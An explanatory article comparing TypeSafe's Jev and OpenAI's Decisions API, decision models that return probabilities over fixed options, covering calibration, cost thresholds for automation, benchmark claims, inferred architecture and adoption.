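# OpenAI's Decisions API and TypeSafe's Jev: the competition in decision models

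## What a decision model does

A decision model is a machine-learning model, or a service built on one, that takes in text or other data and returns one of the answers a developer has fixed in advance, together with a probability. It writes no text. Programmers use decision models for small judgments inside software, such as which team should get a support ticket or whether an email is spam. Usually other code, not a person, reads the output and takes the next step. *A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model* (Copes, 2026) calls the result a smart `if` statement, because it can test whether a message is angry, while plain code is limited to conditions such as whether an order is above $100.

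The startup TypeSafe made the category popular in September 2026 with a model called Jev, and OpenAI followed three weeks later with its Decisions API. TypeSafe's own term is "System One model", which *TypedBench* (2026) explains is a reference to the fast, automatic mode of thought in dual-process psychology. The job is much older than either product. Shao (2026) points out in *Jev, an AI for making quick decisions, has been a viral hit* that email services have long estimated how likely a message is to be spam and moved it to the junk folder if the estimate is above some cut-off.

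### One message, three methods

Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), a page on a website that tests Jev, gives the example of a customer who writes to a company's support desk. The customer says that a third payout this week has bounced, two contractors need their money by Friday, and the status page shows no fault. The company's software has to pick one of four teams to handle the ticket: billing, technical, account or sales.

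The oldest of the three methods is a classifier trained on labelled examples. The company has people label past tickets with the right team, then trains a model until its predictions match the labels. For the new ticket, the classifier quickly and cheaply returns a number for each team. Most of the expense comes earlier, in labelling and training. The categories are fixed after training, so if the company sets up a fifth team, it needs new labelled tickets and another training run.

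A general-purpose language model needs no labelled tickets. The developer describes the four teams in a prompt and asks for the answer in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with perhaps one field for the team and one for the model's confidence. Adding a fifth team takes one more line in the prompt. The drawback is that the model generates its reply one token at a time, where a token is a piece of text about three quarters of a word long. *Jev's Architecture Unmasked* (Hume, 2026) describes how the model processes the prompt, predicts one token, feeds that token back in and repeats. The model can process the prompt's tokens in parallel because they are all known at the start, but it can't predict each token of the reply until it has predicted the one before. A 30-token reply therefore takes about 30 sequential passes through the model, many of them to produce brackets, quotation marks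 and field names.

Output tokens also cost about five times as much as input tokens, according to *Introducing System One Models and Jev* by TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026). At that ratio, a 40-token reply to a 200-token prompt makes up half the bill.

A decision model takes the same written descriptions of the four teams, again without labelled tickets, but stops once it has processed the input. Hume argues that by then the model holds a rich internal representation of the message, which a small added function can turn into one number per team. Hume was inferring Jev's design, which TypeSafe has not published. Ordinary code then puts the numbers into JSON.

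Jevals put four questions about the payout ticket to both kinds of model. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, asked for brief answers in prose, took 1.38 seconds, and Jev took 0.45 seconds. The two models agreed on all four answers, including the one about billing, but only Jev gave probabilities. These times come from one ticket on one day, so they illustrate the difference in speed but don't establish its typical size.

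The most accurate method depends largely on whether labelled examples exist. On 7 October, Cornelißen (2026) noted in the German explainer *Decision-Modelle* that a well-trained classifier can beat a decision model at a fixed task, but knew of no neutral comparison on the same data. Rafe and Das (2026) published one that month in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*. In one of their tests, each method sorted 616 queries from online-banking customers into 77 categories. A classifier trained on labelled queries of this kind got 95.0% right, and a simple statistical classifier on top of a small text-embedding model got 93.7%. Jev got 82.1%, as did Gemma-4-31B, a downloadable language model from Google, when it wrote its answers as JSON.

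Labels added about 13 percentage points there. They helped less when the task was to predict whether an online discussion would turn into a personal attack. The trained classifier scored 59.2% and Jev 55.8%, where guessing gives 50%, and the gap was not statistically significant. Still, a company with plenty of labelled tickets and stable categories has good reason to keep using a trained classifier. The decision model suits a company that has no labels or whose categories keep changing. It was as accurate as a good language model on the banking queries, so its advantage over one has to come from speed, price and the quality of its probabilities.

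### Three types of question

According to Cornelißen, vendors offer almost the same three types of question under slightly different names. Jevals recorded the answers below from Jev for the payout ticket.

| Type | TypeSafe's name | OpenAI's name | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question | noul | predicate | Does the customer need a reply today? | Yes, 0.89 |
| Choice | choice | choice | Which team should handle this ticket? | Billing, 0.97 |
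| Score | score | score | How frustrated is the customer? | Frustrated, 0.66; average level 2.34 |

For a score, the developer describes ordered levels, here calm (0), mildly annoyed (1), frustrated (2) and angry (3), and the model assigns a probability to each. Jev's score is the average of the levels, weighted by those probabilities. In an example with invented numbers, Copes gives level 1 a probability of 0.1 and level 2 a probability of 0.9, so the score is 1.9. The 2.34 in the table is about a third of the way from frustrated to angry. Code that acts on a score should look at the whole distribution, because the average can mislead. A model that puts half its probability on calm and half on frustrated returns a score of 1, "mildly annoyed", even though it gave that level no probability.

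### Calibration

A probability is useful to software only if it matches what happens. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard definition of a calibrated model, which is that the probability it attaches to a group of answers equals the share of them that are right. When a calibrated model routes support tickets and gives its choice of team a probability of 0.80, that choice is right about 80% of the time.

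Researchers need cases with known answers to measure this. Rafe and Das sort a model's answers by probability into ten groups of equal size, compare the average probability in each group with the share of correct answers, and average the ten gaps. A group with an average probability of 0.97 in which 90% of the answers are right has a gap of 0.07. Jev's average gap was 0.032 when it sorted requests to a virtual assistant into 150 categories, which is very good. On four social-science tasks, including judging politeness and emotion, it was 0.251. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), a University of Bonn study of 37 datasets, found that the probabilities of Jev's choice answers were well calibrated. So a model's probabilities can be trustworthy on one task and poor on another, and developers can't tell from a vendor's general claim whether they will be trustworthy on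 their own tickets.

Calibration is also different from accuracy. Laya, a small open decision model, got 1% of the banking queries right because the 77 category descriptions did not fit into its input. Its calibration error there was still only 0.072, practically the same as Jev's 0.073, because Laya's probabilities were correspondingly low.

A language model can also produce a number if the prompt asks for one, such as "90% confident" next to its answer. But that figure is generated text like the rest of the reply, and the chance that the model writes it is not the chance that its answer is right. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) attributes the problem to training, in which the model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports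 that stated figures cluster near the top of the range however well the model performs. In the tests of *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. One of the models, Gemma-3-4B, is small and was right only 16% of the time, so these are bad cases and weaker evidence about the best current models.

The alternative is to use the probability that the model internally assigns to each possible answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that earlier studies disagree about which method is better, and that the result can depend on how one measures. In Rafe and Das's results for the banking queries, the confidence that Gemma-4-31B wrote out had a calibration error of 0.071, as good as Jev's, while its internal probabilities had an error of 0.176. A written "90% confident" may therefore be about right, but one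 can only find out by comparing such statements with outcomes. The same is true of a decision model's probabilities. They add up to one by construction, but *System One Models for Wireless Decision-Making* (2026) points out that they can still be systematically too high.

### When software should act alone

Calibration matters because developers use the model's probabilities to decide what a program does. In Shao's customer-service example, the program routes a message automatically if the probability is above a threshold and flags it for a person if it is below. The right threshold depends on how much harm a misrouted message does and how much time a review takes.

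Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right. If the software acts alone, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of an error. If a person checks the case first, the company pays for the check. The software should act alone when

(1 − p) × cost of an error < cost of a check.

Suppose a misrouted ticket costs the company $20 and having a person check it costs $1. The software should then skip the check only if p exceeds 0.95. Jev gave a probability of 0.97 that the payout ticket belonged with billing. Sending it there unchecked has an expected cost of $0.60, which is less than the cost of a check, so the software should send it on. Jev also gave a probability of 0.93 that the customer was not asking for a refund. If a mistake there also costs $20, the expected cost is $1.40, so a person should check that answer.

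The rule assumes that the person is always right. If reviewers get 2% of cases wrong, the expected cost of a check rises to $1.40 and the threshold drops to 0.93. The rule also assumes that all mistakes cost the same, which is often false. Rushing a reply that could have waited might cost $2, and at 0.89 for "needs a reply today" the expected cost of hurrying is only $0.22. The threshold therefore depends on the business and may differ for each question put to the same model. Developers have to compare the threshold with the answer's probability. Jev also returns a separate "confidence" figure, which measures how concentrated the probabilities are on one answer. In a sample reply that Cornelißen reproduces, the top option has a probability of 0.85 and the confidence is 0.78, so the number to use is 0.85.

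Now suppose the model is badly calibrated and returns 0.97 when it is right only 90% of the time. The software computes an expected cost of $0.60, which is less than the $1 check, so it routes the ticket automatically. The true expected cost is 10% of $20, or $2. Over 10,000 tickets, the company ends up $10,000 worse off than if people had checked every one. Nothing in the program looks broken, because each ticket went to a real team with a high probability attached.

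Developers can often correct this with a few hundred cases whose answers they know. The usual method, temperature scaling, uses one fitted number, the temperature, to move all of a model's probabilities towards or away from certainty. For a question with two options, a temperature of about 1.6 turns 0.97 into 0.90, which is below the threshold, so the ticket goes to a person. Rafe and Das fitted a separate temperature for each social-science task and cut Jev's pooled error from 0.251 to 0.038, although errors on individual tasks stayed higher.

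Better probabilities do not make a model more capable, however, and if a calibrated model's confidence is often low, people still have to make most of the decisions. In the $20 example, the company breaks even when 5% of the automated cases are wrong. Rafe and Das calculated the share of decisions Jev could make alone within that limit. It was 93% for the virtual-assistant requests and zero for the social-science tasks. For a set of office workflows, including invoices and security incidents, it was 13%, even though Jev's calibration error there was only 0.033. Another AI model supplied the reference answers for that set, so some of Jev's apparent errors may just be disagreements with that model.

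The checker can be a stronger model instead of a person. This raises accuracy only if the stronger model does better than the first on the cases it receives, which are likely to be the hard ones.

### Allowed answers and correct answers

Almeida writes that Jev "*can't* hallucinate". This is true in the narrow sense that Jev can only return an option from the developer's list, so it will never route a ticket to a team that doesn't exist. This guarantee has practical value. In the virtual-assistant test, for example, the language model Qwen3.6-27B was supposed to name a category by its short code, but in 160 of 600 replies it added the category's description after the code. The test program could not match those replies to an option. Rafe and Das scored the model at 68.3%, and at 90.7% once they accepted the longer form.

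An allowed answer can still be wrong. Jev scored 82.1% on the banking queries, so it would have put about 110 of the 616 customers in the wrong category, even though every answer was allowed. Software that forces a language model's output to fit a schema, a description of the permitted format, provides a similar guarantee, but the output can still be wrong.

The list may also lack the right answer. If someone sends the support desk a job application, the model must still divide its probability among billing, technical, account and sales. A low top probability is then a useful but imperfect warning. When Rafe and Das mixed in requests that fitted none of the 150 categories, ranking requests by Jev's top probability put one that fitted a category above one that didn't about 92% of the time, against 99% for the best trained classifier. Developers can add an option such as "something else", which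 at least gives the model a correct answer to choose.

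## Jev, the model that made the category popular

Diogo Almeida, Erik Gafni and Sasha Sheng founded TypeSafe, a San Francisco company, in 2024. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a page about a conference talk, gives their backgrounds. Almeida, the chief executive, came from OpenAI. He had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers people prefer, and InstructGPT, which used RLHF to make language models follow instructions. Gafni, the chief technology officer, had founded Ravel, a company that applied AI to DNA sequencing. Sheng, the chief operating officer, had been a research engineer at Meta.

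In the launch post, Almeida explains why he left chat models. His work at OpenAI fed into ChatGPT, and for a time he thought chat models might lead to artificial general intelligence. But models became very good at conversation without automating much, and he decided that something large was missing. RLHF rewards text that human raters like. A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rewards outputs that a program can check, such as a mathematical proof. Choosing a team for a support ticket fits neither method well, because no program can check the choice and no person needs to read it.

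Almeida's main complaint is that a model can't automate a task, even if it is right 95% of the time, when it gives no sign of which answers are wrong. Out of 1,000 tickets, it would send 50 to the wrong team, and a company would have to check all 1,000 to find them. If the model instead gave low probabilities to 100 tickets, including all 50 mistakes, people would need to check only those 100. This argument holds only if the model does give low probabilities to the tickets it gets wrong.

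TypeSafe released Jev in early access, with a waiting list, on 15 September 2026. The company had worked in secret for two years and had $40 million in seed funding. Developers could send requests to TypeSafe's servers but could not download the model, because TypeSafe published no weights. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) adds that there were no public benchmark scores and no model card, which usually describes a model's training and limits. Jev is named after William Stanley Jevons, the economist known for the paradox that people use more of a resource when it becomes cheaper to use.

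### One request, three questions

An application sends Jev a state and one or more questions in a single request. Willison (2026) explains in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* that the state can be a piece of text, a list of texts or a set of named fields, such as a customer record. The unofficial Japanese guide *Jev 図解ガイド* reproduces the example from TypeSafe's quick-start page, in which the state is a message from a customer who has tried for three days to connect an account with the payment company Stripe, is losing sales and wants help as soon as possible. The request contains three questions about the message.

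| Question | Type | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which team should handle this? | Choice | technical 0.840, billing 0.159, sales 0.001 | 0.596 |
| How frustrated is the customer? | Score | 1.035, where 0 is calm, 1 is unhappy but polite and 2 is furious | 0.842 |
| Does the message convey urgency? | Yes/no | 0.999 | none |

For the first question, the confidence is well below the top probability of 0.840 because billing has a sizeable share of the probability. Botmonster Tech reports that TypeSafe suggests acting on answers with high confidence, reviewing those in the middle and passing the lowest to a person. The cut-offs have to come from tests on past tickets, since a confidence of 0.596 does not mean a 59.6% chance of being right.

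The *Introduction* to TypeSafe's documentation explains that Jev evaluates all the questions in parallel and in isolation, so extra questions barely change the response time. It also means that no answer can depend on another. If the developer added a yes/no question about whether this is a billing problem, its answer might not match the 0.159 that billing received in the first question. The application's code has to enforce any consistency between answers.

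TypeSafe advises developers to ask only what a knowledgeable person could judge in a few seconds, and to split up anything harder. To assess a startup's pitch, for example, a developer would ask separately about market size, technical feasibility and differentiation, then combine the three scores with their own formula. If priorities change, they can adjust the weights without rewriting the questions. Combining probabilities requires care, because two answers at 0.9 give a 0.81 chance that both are right only if their errors are independent, and errors about the same confusing message often aren't.

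Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, and output is free. In Copes's sample exchange, three questions about a sponsorship enquiry use 210 input tokens. A million requests of that size would cost about $8.82.

### Training for honest probabilities

TypeSafe calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. According to AI Engineer, the goal is calibration. TypeSafe has not shared the research behind the method, so outsiders don't know exactly what it rewards.

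A standard way to pursue this goal shows what such training has to do. Suppose the model states a probability q for an event whose true probability is p, and training penalises it by the square of the gap between q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

The expected penalty is lowest when q equals p. If the true probability is 0.8, stating 0.8 gives an expected penalty of 0.16, while stating either 0.6 or 1.0 gives 0.20. Training that only counts right and wrong answers doesn't reward accurate probabilities, because a correct answer scores the same whether the model gave it 51% or 99%. TypeSafe may use this penalty, a related one or something different.

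Molas (2026) argues in *Jev can't be calibrated* that no method can make Jev's probabilities right for every customer, because calibration depends on the data as well as on the model. Two companies might receive the same vague email about an unpaid invoice. At a company with many small suppliers, 30% of such emails might be spam, and at a company with none, 90%. Jev gets the same text and question from both, so it returns the same probability, which must be wrong for at least one of them. The argument weakens if developers describe their company in the state, because the inputs then differ, but Jev still lacks data on how either company's emails turned out. Molas advises treating the probabilities as scores and recalibrating them on one's own labelled examples.

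In *The Thirty-Cent Judge*, paddo (2026) noted that TypeSafe had not published a calibration curve at launch. A calibration curve is a chart that compares stated probabilities with results. Early outside evidence supports Molas. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) found that only 44% of the answers to which Jev gave a probability between 0.6 and 0.7 were right.

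### What Hume inferred about the design

Hume tried to work out Jev's design by sending it about 10,000 requests, varying the length of the input and the order of the questions, and looking for patterns in the response times. He also searched TypeSafe's documentation and earlier research for designs that would fit. He could measure only Jev's answers and response times, so his account of its design is inference.

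In his proposed design, Jev starts from a pretrained causal transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, in which each token can use only information from the tokens before it. The model processes the state first and stores the intermediate results. These results don't depend on the questions, which come later, so every question can reuse them.

Next, the model processes each question and its allowed answers in a separate branch, which can use the stored state but not the other branches. Sharing a long state saves a lot of computation. For example, if a 5,000-token incident report comes with 50 questions of 40 tokens each, separate requests would process 50 × 5,040 = 252,000 tokens. With a shared state, the model processes 5,000 + 50 × 40 = 7,000 tokens, which is 36 times fewer. The saving in computation is somewhat smaller because each branch still has to read from the stored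 state.

Within a branch, the options interact before the model chooses among them. This matters most for an option such as "something else", whose meaning depends on the rest of the list. A model that scored each option separately could not determine whether a job application belongs under "something else" or under a recruitment option elsewhere on the list.

The last step is the readout, the small added function that produces a probability for each option. Hume thinks training shapes these probabilities directly and that the confidence figure is calculated from them afterwards.

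TypeSafe itself states that Jev judges questions in parallel and in isolation and generates no text, so those claims don't depend on Hume's work. Hume considers shared computation and direct probability outputs much better supported than the rest of his account. Response times alone can't confirm the sharing, though. If 50 questions take barely longer than one, TypeSafe might be processing the state once, or running 50 copies of the job at the same time on different chips. The copies would be hard to afford at TypeSafe's price, which supports Hume's explanation but doesn't prove it.

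Hume's least certain proposal is that Jev is a sparse "mixture of experts", a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token. His main reason is that this design would suit the task so well that it would be odd for TypeSafe not to use it. It is reasonable to guess that engineers would choose this design, but that is weak evidence that TypeSafe did.

### The speed and cost claims

TypeSafe's best-known claim is that Jev is up to 194 times faster and 445 times cheaper than language models. The figures come from its own test, in which each model worked through cases from four office workflows, including customer service and invoice processing. Botmonster Tech reproduces the results. The last two columns below are calculated from them and are approximate because Jev's published cost and time are rounded.

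| Model | Accuracy | Cost per case | Time per case | Jev cheaper by | Jev faster by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 74.1% | $0.0836 | 23.3 s | 209× | 58× |
| Opus 5 | 73.1% | $0.1761 | 37.8 s | 440× | 95× |
| Terra | 67.9% | $0.0304 | 10.1 s | 76× | 25× |
| Sonnet 5 | 67.8% | $0.1174 | 78.1 s | 294× | 195× |
| Jev | 67.8% | $0.0004 | 0.4 s | | |
| Luna | 66.8% | $0.0033 | 12.9 s | 8× | 32× |
| Haiku 4.5 | 53.6% | $0.0195 | 12.5 s | 49× | 31× |

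The two headline figures compare Jev with different models. Jev was 194 times faster than Sonnet 5, the slowest model, and 445 times cheaper than Opus 5, the most expensive. Opus 5 also scored five percentage points higher than Jev, so a company that switched from Opus 5 to Jev would give up some accuracy for the lower price.

The comparison with Luna, OpenAI's small general-purpose model, is more useful to a developer who already wants something cheap. Luna scored one point lower than Jev and cost about eight times as much, so the saving from using Jev is still large but far less than 445-fold.

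The accuracy column also calls for caution, because TypeSafe had no human labels for these cases. It measured accuracy as agreement with the averaged answers of two other models that had reasoned at length, which paddo identifies as GPT-6 and Fable 5.1. If both models make the same mistake, a correct answer from Jev counts as wrong. TypeSafe discloses this and also says that its own staff wrote the workflows.

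TypeSafe also considers the advertised gains the high end of what it expects in practice, according to *Jev and LLMs* (Ibryam, 2026). Almeida writes that staff generally ran the published tests from laptops on the US West Coast, close to the company's servers, so customers further away will wait longer. He also concedes that TypeSafe can't prove it isn't subsidising the price, though he expects the price to fall.

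The speed advantage also depends on how much a language model writes before it answers. Almeida's launch post gives typical response times of 3 to 329 seconds for leading language models and 70 to 500 milliseconds for Jev. But Gemini 3.8 Flash took only about three times as long as Jev when Jevals prompted it for brief answers about the payout ticket. A developer who now uses a small model with short replies can expect a speedup closer to threefold than to 194-fold.

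Jev is still fast enough for some uses that would be impractical with a slow model. As a demonstration, TypeSafe had it play the video game Doom from a text description of enemies, health and ammunition. Jev chose an action about ten times a second, which cost roughly $7 an hour, or a fiftieth of a cent per action.

Jack & Jill, a recruitment company, uses Jev for a more ordinary task. It scores 6,000 candidates for each open job and passes the best 2,000 to a second model. According to TypeSafe's October 2026 account, relayed by AI Engineer, Jack & Jill replaced Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with Jev for the first step and cut the cost per 1,000 candidates from about 76 cents to 9 cents. Before switching, the company ran both models on the same candidates for 150 jobs. Jev's shortlists kept 94.6% of the people whom hiring managers later asked to meet, and Gemini's kept 93.9%, a difference that was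 not statistically significant.

So Jev did the job equally well for about an eighth of the price, roughly the same ratio as with Luna. This saves about $4 per job opening. If a company already uses a cheap model, Jev's low price matters mainly when it has a very large number of decisions to make.

### Documented limits

According to Botmonster Tech, TypeSafe's documentation warns that Jev can't count, compare dates or do arithmetic. Hume's proposed design may explain why, since a model that stops after processing its input can't write out the steps of a calculation and use each one in the next, as a language model can. Jev showed a similar weakness in the workflow test, scoring 61.8% on invoice processing against Sol's 79.1%, though it came second of the seven models on customer service, with 76.0%.

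Developers can often avoid the problem by leaving the numbers to ordinary code. AI Engineer describes an example by Allie Laabs of TypeSafe in which Jev only judges how likely a customer is to want a refund. The application then checks whether the customer is eligible and enforces the limit on refunds. If the policy allows refunds for 30 days, code can count the days since the purchase exactly and at almost no cost.

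A request to Jev can hold up to 64,000 tokens, and the state and the longest question together can use up to 32,000 of them. A choice can have up to 255 options, and a score can have between 2 and 10 levels. At launch, Jev accepted only text. Version 1.14 added a question type that returns the position of an object in an image. TypeSafe recommends this question type for prototypes.

Customers can't fine-tune Jev, that is, train it further on their own examples. Every account uses the same weights, so developers can change Jev's behaviour only through the state and the wording of the questions. They should also check which version they are calling, because "jev-latest" points to whatever version is current, and a threshold tuned on one version may not suit the next.

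Willison objects that Jev gives no reasons. Language models can't reliably explain their decisions either, but Jev returns only numbers, so a developer can't see which part of an email made it look like spam. As an experiment, he asked Jev whether each city in the San Francisco Bay Area was a "good city". Cupertino scored highest and East Palo Alto lowest, and nothing in the output showed why. He hoped that nobody would use Jev to rank job applicants, because the scores could hide bias. Jack & Jill does use Jev to rank applicants. The company's test measured how well the shortlists matched hiring managers' choices, so if the managers were biased, a model that copied their bias would have scored well.

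### Evidence of an early lead

The strongest figures on Jev's early popularity come from Vercel, which hosts web applications. Its AI Gateway gives developers access to models from many companies through one service. Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history*, published on 18 September, reported that nearly 13% of the gateway's paid teams had used Jev within 24 hours of its arrival. That was about twice the share for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and more than six times the share for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. No other recent launch had reached 7% in the same time.

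These counts measure actual use, so they are better evidence than views or likes on social media. But Vercel counted teams, and a team that sent one test request counts as much as a team that sent a million. Jev was also very cheap to try. Paddo ran it on a backlog of 9,081 uncertain product matches in 13 minutes for 32 cents. A price that low makes it easy to start using a model, even for teams that try it once and don't return to it.

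The comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic probably overstates Jev's popularity too. Many developers didn't need Vercel's gateway to use GPT-5.6 because they could already get it directly from OpenAI, whereas TypeSafe had a waiting list. In *TypeSafe Jev now available in AI Gateway*, the hosting company Netlify offered its customers Jev without a separate access key, and Vercel's gateway provided similar access. Some of Vercel's Jev users would presumably have gone straight to TypeSafe if they could. Vercel also had a reason to publicise the launch because it sells access to Jev, though it said the next test was whether the early adoption would last.

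Other companies also added Jev quickly. Vercel offered it on 16 September and Netlify a day later, according to Firerun's *Netlify's AI Gateway Gets a Model Built to Decide, Not Chat* (2026). Jev's requests don't fit the format that most language-model services share, so Vercel and OpenRouter, another reseller, each had to build a new type of interface for typed questions. Botmonster Tech regards this as a bigger commitment than any number of hobby projects. It shows that the resellers expected demand, but the work took only days, and they could also use the new interfaces for Jev's competitors.

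Botmonster Tech also counted more than 3,000 public code projects about Jev on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, within five days of the launch. Willison called the amount of activity extremely impressive. He cites one project that makes Jev write text by repeatedly asking it which character should come next, with terrible results, and another that asks it how many spaces to add in front of a piece of text, a task that takes one line of ordinary code. Kev, a more serious project, recreates Jev's approach with downloadable models. It is further evidence of interest in Jev, but it also gives developers an alternative to it.

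Together, the figures show that Jev attracted more attention and more first-time users than any decision model before OpenAI's entry. They don't measure how many of those users stayed, how many put Jev into a finished product or how much they spent. That would require data such as the share of first-day teams still sending requests a month later, or the volume of requests from live applications.

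TypeSafe also had little time to turn attention into regular use. Saha (2026), writing on 20 October in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, names Jev as the start of the wave, followed by products from Perplexity, Liquid and Cloudflare, and then by OpenAI's Decisions API. Jev's design did not lock customers in, either. TypeSafe supplies a Python adapter that sends the same choice, score and yes/no questions to other language models, so developers can test an alternative without rewriting their questions.

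## OpenAI's Decisions API, from preview to general release

OpenAI previewed its Decisions API on 29 September 2026 at DevDay, its developer conference, two weeks after Jev's launch. The service runs on GPT-6 Luna, a new version of the company's small general-purpose model. OpenAI opened a public beta on 6 October and made the service generally available on 22 October.

The dates below come from OpenAI's *Changelog*, except for the preview date, which comes from *OpenAI 推出 Decisions API，与 Jev 正面竞争* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews.

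| Date | Step | What it brought |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Release of GPT-6 Luna | A model that reads text and images and writes text |
| 29 September | Preview of the Decisions API | The promise of answers in about 150 milliseconds, from text or images |
| 6 October | Public beta | Access for developers, with up to 200 questions per request |
| 15 October | Link to GPT-Live | Decisions during voice conversations |
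| 22 October | General release | 400 questions per request, images inside questions, native JSON, caching, processing in the US and EU |

Willison (2026) noted in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* that the beta accepted images, while Jev took only text at the time. With the general release, developers can now attach an image to a single question as well as to the material that all the questions share. They can also pass a customer record or an order directly as JSON, and they pay less for material that repeats an earlier request.

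With regional processing, the model runs on servers in the US or the EU, which matters to companies with rules about where their data may go. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) adds that eligible customers can have OpenAI keep none of their data, and that the company has installed more capacity in several parts of Asia to shorten response times there.

The service then stayed much the same for at least two weeks, and OpenAI lists no further change to it up to 5 November. A 10 November entry in OpenAI's *release notes* is about where the GPT-6 Luna model's computation runs, and may not apply to the Decisions API.

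### One request, with a photo

OpenAI's developer guide, *Decisions*, covers the same three types of question that Jev offers. An invented example shows how they work with images and JSON. A furniture shop's customer uploads a photo of a table with a broken leg and writes that it arrived that way and that guests are coming on Saturday. The shop's software sends the photo, the message and the JSON record of the order as context in one request, along with three questions.

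The first is a yes/no question about whether the photo shows damage to the product. The developer attaches the catalogue picture of the table to this question so that the model can compare the photo with an intact table. The answer is a probability, such as 0.96.

The second is a choice between four next steps: send a new leg, replace the whole table, ask for a better photo, or something else. The API returns one of the four and, 杨 reports, a confidence figure. The third is a score for how bad the damage is. The developer describes three levels, from a scratch to an unusable table, and the API rates the photo against them.

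Ordinary code does the rest. It checks that the order is recent enough for a free repair, looks up whether the warehouse has the leg, and compares the model's figures with the shop's thresholds. 杨 recommends a similar split for companies that already have a rule engine, which is software that applies fixed business rules. In this setup, the Decisions API suggests an answer when the rules don't clearly cover a case, and the rule engine makes the final decision.

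On the day the beta opened, Willison published the API's reply to a yes/no question about whether a photo of two pelicans contained any mammals. The reply's three fields were the question's type, its name and a probability of 0.0. The answer is right, but developers shouldn't read the zero literally, because a model can always be wrong about a photo. A program that multiplies probabilities will also get zero if any one of them is zero.

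The limit of 400 questions helps developers with long checklists. A marketplace with 400 rules for product listings could check a new one against all of them in a single request, where the beta would have needed two.

### Decisions in a live conversation

The link to GPT-Live is the only addition that depends on another OpenAI product. GPT-Live is a voice model that can listen and speak at the same time, while a second model does any harder reasoning in the background. Developers can connect it to the Decisions API in two ways. GPT-Live can request a decision itself, or the application can request one whenever a new piece of the transcript arrives, whether the user or GPT-Live is speaking.

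With the second method, software can act before a sentence ends. For example, a learner might use a language app to practise ordering in a Spanish restaurant. As soon as the transcript contains the word for soup, the app asks which dish the learner wants and shows a bowl of soup on the screen. If the learner then says "no, the salad", the app has to remove the soup. That does no harm in a language lesson, but in a banking app it would be better to wait for the end of the sentence before moving money.

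Acting on each piece of transcript also increases the number of requests. A sentence that arrives in 15 pieces can trigger 15 requests with mostly the same content, so the lower price for repeated material is especially useful here.

### What it means to run on GPT-6 Luna

TypeSafe spent two years on Jev and trained it specifically to give accurate probabilities. OpenAI previewed the Decisions API a week after releasing Luna, the model it runs on. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes the product as focusing "Luna's intelligence on questions with bounded answers", which leaves unclear whether OpenAI trained Luna further for this purpose.

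Some details suggest that OpenAI did little or no extra training. Developers request the model as "gpt-6-luna", the same name they use to generate text, whereas OpenAI gives its specialised models their own names, such as GPT-6 Cyber for security work and GPT-6 Rosalind for biology. The price per input token is also the same as Luna's. But OpenAI might have prepared Luna for decisions before its release, or might run a modified version under the old name.

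A language model can make decisions without further training because it already calculates a probability for every possible next token. Suppose the prompt lists four teams, labeled A, B, C and D, with an instruction to answer with one letter. The model might give A a probability of 0.60, B 0.20, C and D 0.05 each, and all other text 0.10. The software discards the other text and divides the four remaining numbers by their sum, 0.90, which gives 0.67 for A, 0.22 for B, and just under 0.06 each for C and D. The model doesn't have to generate any text. OpenAI may use a more elaborate method, but this one is enough to turn a text model into a decision model.

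If OpenAI did take this route, that would explain the quick launch. OpenAI would not have needed to collect example decisions or do a training run, so most of the work would have been on the interface and the servers. Running costs would also be low, because the same copies of Luna could handle both text and decisions, and a decision skips writing the reply, which is the slow part.

The drawback would be that the probabilities might not be reliable, because ordinary training for a chat or reasoning model doesn't make the probability it gives each letter match how often that letter is right. In the banking test by Rafe and Das, the internal probabilities of the general-purpose model Gemma-4-31B were much worse calibrated than Jev's. Luna is a different model from a different company and may do better, but developers should check its probabilities against known answers before letting software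 act on them.

Accuracy could suffer too, because Luna, like Jev, has little or no time to write out intermediate steps if it answers in 150 milliseconds. This may not matter for sorting documents, but Luna will probably do better through the ordinary interface on questions that take several steps, such as whether an invoice matches three earlier orders.

The Decisions API shares GPT-6 Luna with other products, so changes to the model can affect the API too. On 25 September, before anyone could use the API, OpenAI fixed a fault in how the model processed images and advised customers who use images to rerun their tests. A similar fix today could shift the probabilities for every question about a photo, and developers would need to check any thresholds they had already set.

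### Ten times faster than what?

OpenAI's main speed claim at the general release was that the Decisions API is "up to 10x faster than GPT‑6 Luna through the Responses API", OpenAI's standard interface for generating text. The Decisions API also uses Luna, so the claim is about how much time a developer saves by asking the same model for a decision instead of a written answer. It does not compare the Decisions API with Jev.

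OpenAI worded its speed claim more carefully over time. For the beta, it wrote that the new service was "10x faster than the Responses API". In the later version, it names the model and claims a speedup of up to ten times.

How much speed a developer gains depends on how much text Luna was generating before, so a tenfold gain and a twofold gain can both be true of the same service. Suppose, as a made-up example, that Luna takes 100 milliseconds to process a request and 5 milliseconds to generate each token. With 180 tokens of reasoning and reply, a request takes 1,000 milliseconds, and dropping the text makes it ten times as fast. If the developer had already cut the output to 20 tokens, the request takes 200 milliseconds, and dropping the text makes it only twice as fast.

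The 150 milliseconds that OpenAI announced at DevDay is within the 70 to 500 milliseconds that Almeida gave for Jev. Vendors' figures like these can't show which is faster, because the requests, the distances to the servers and the timing methods all differ.

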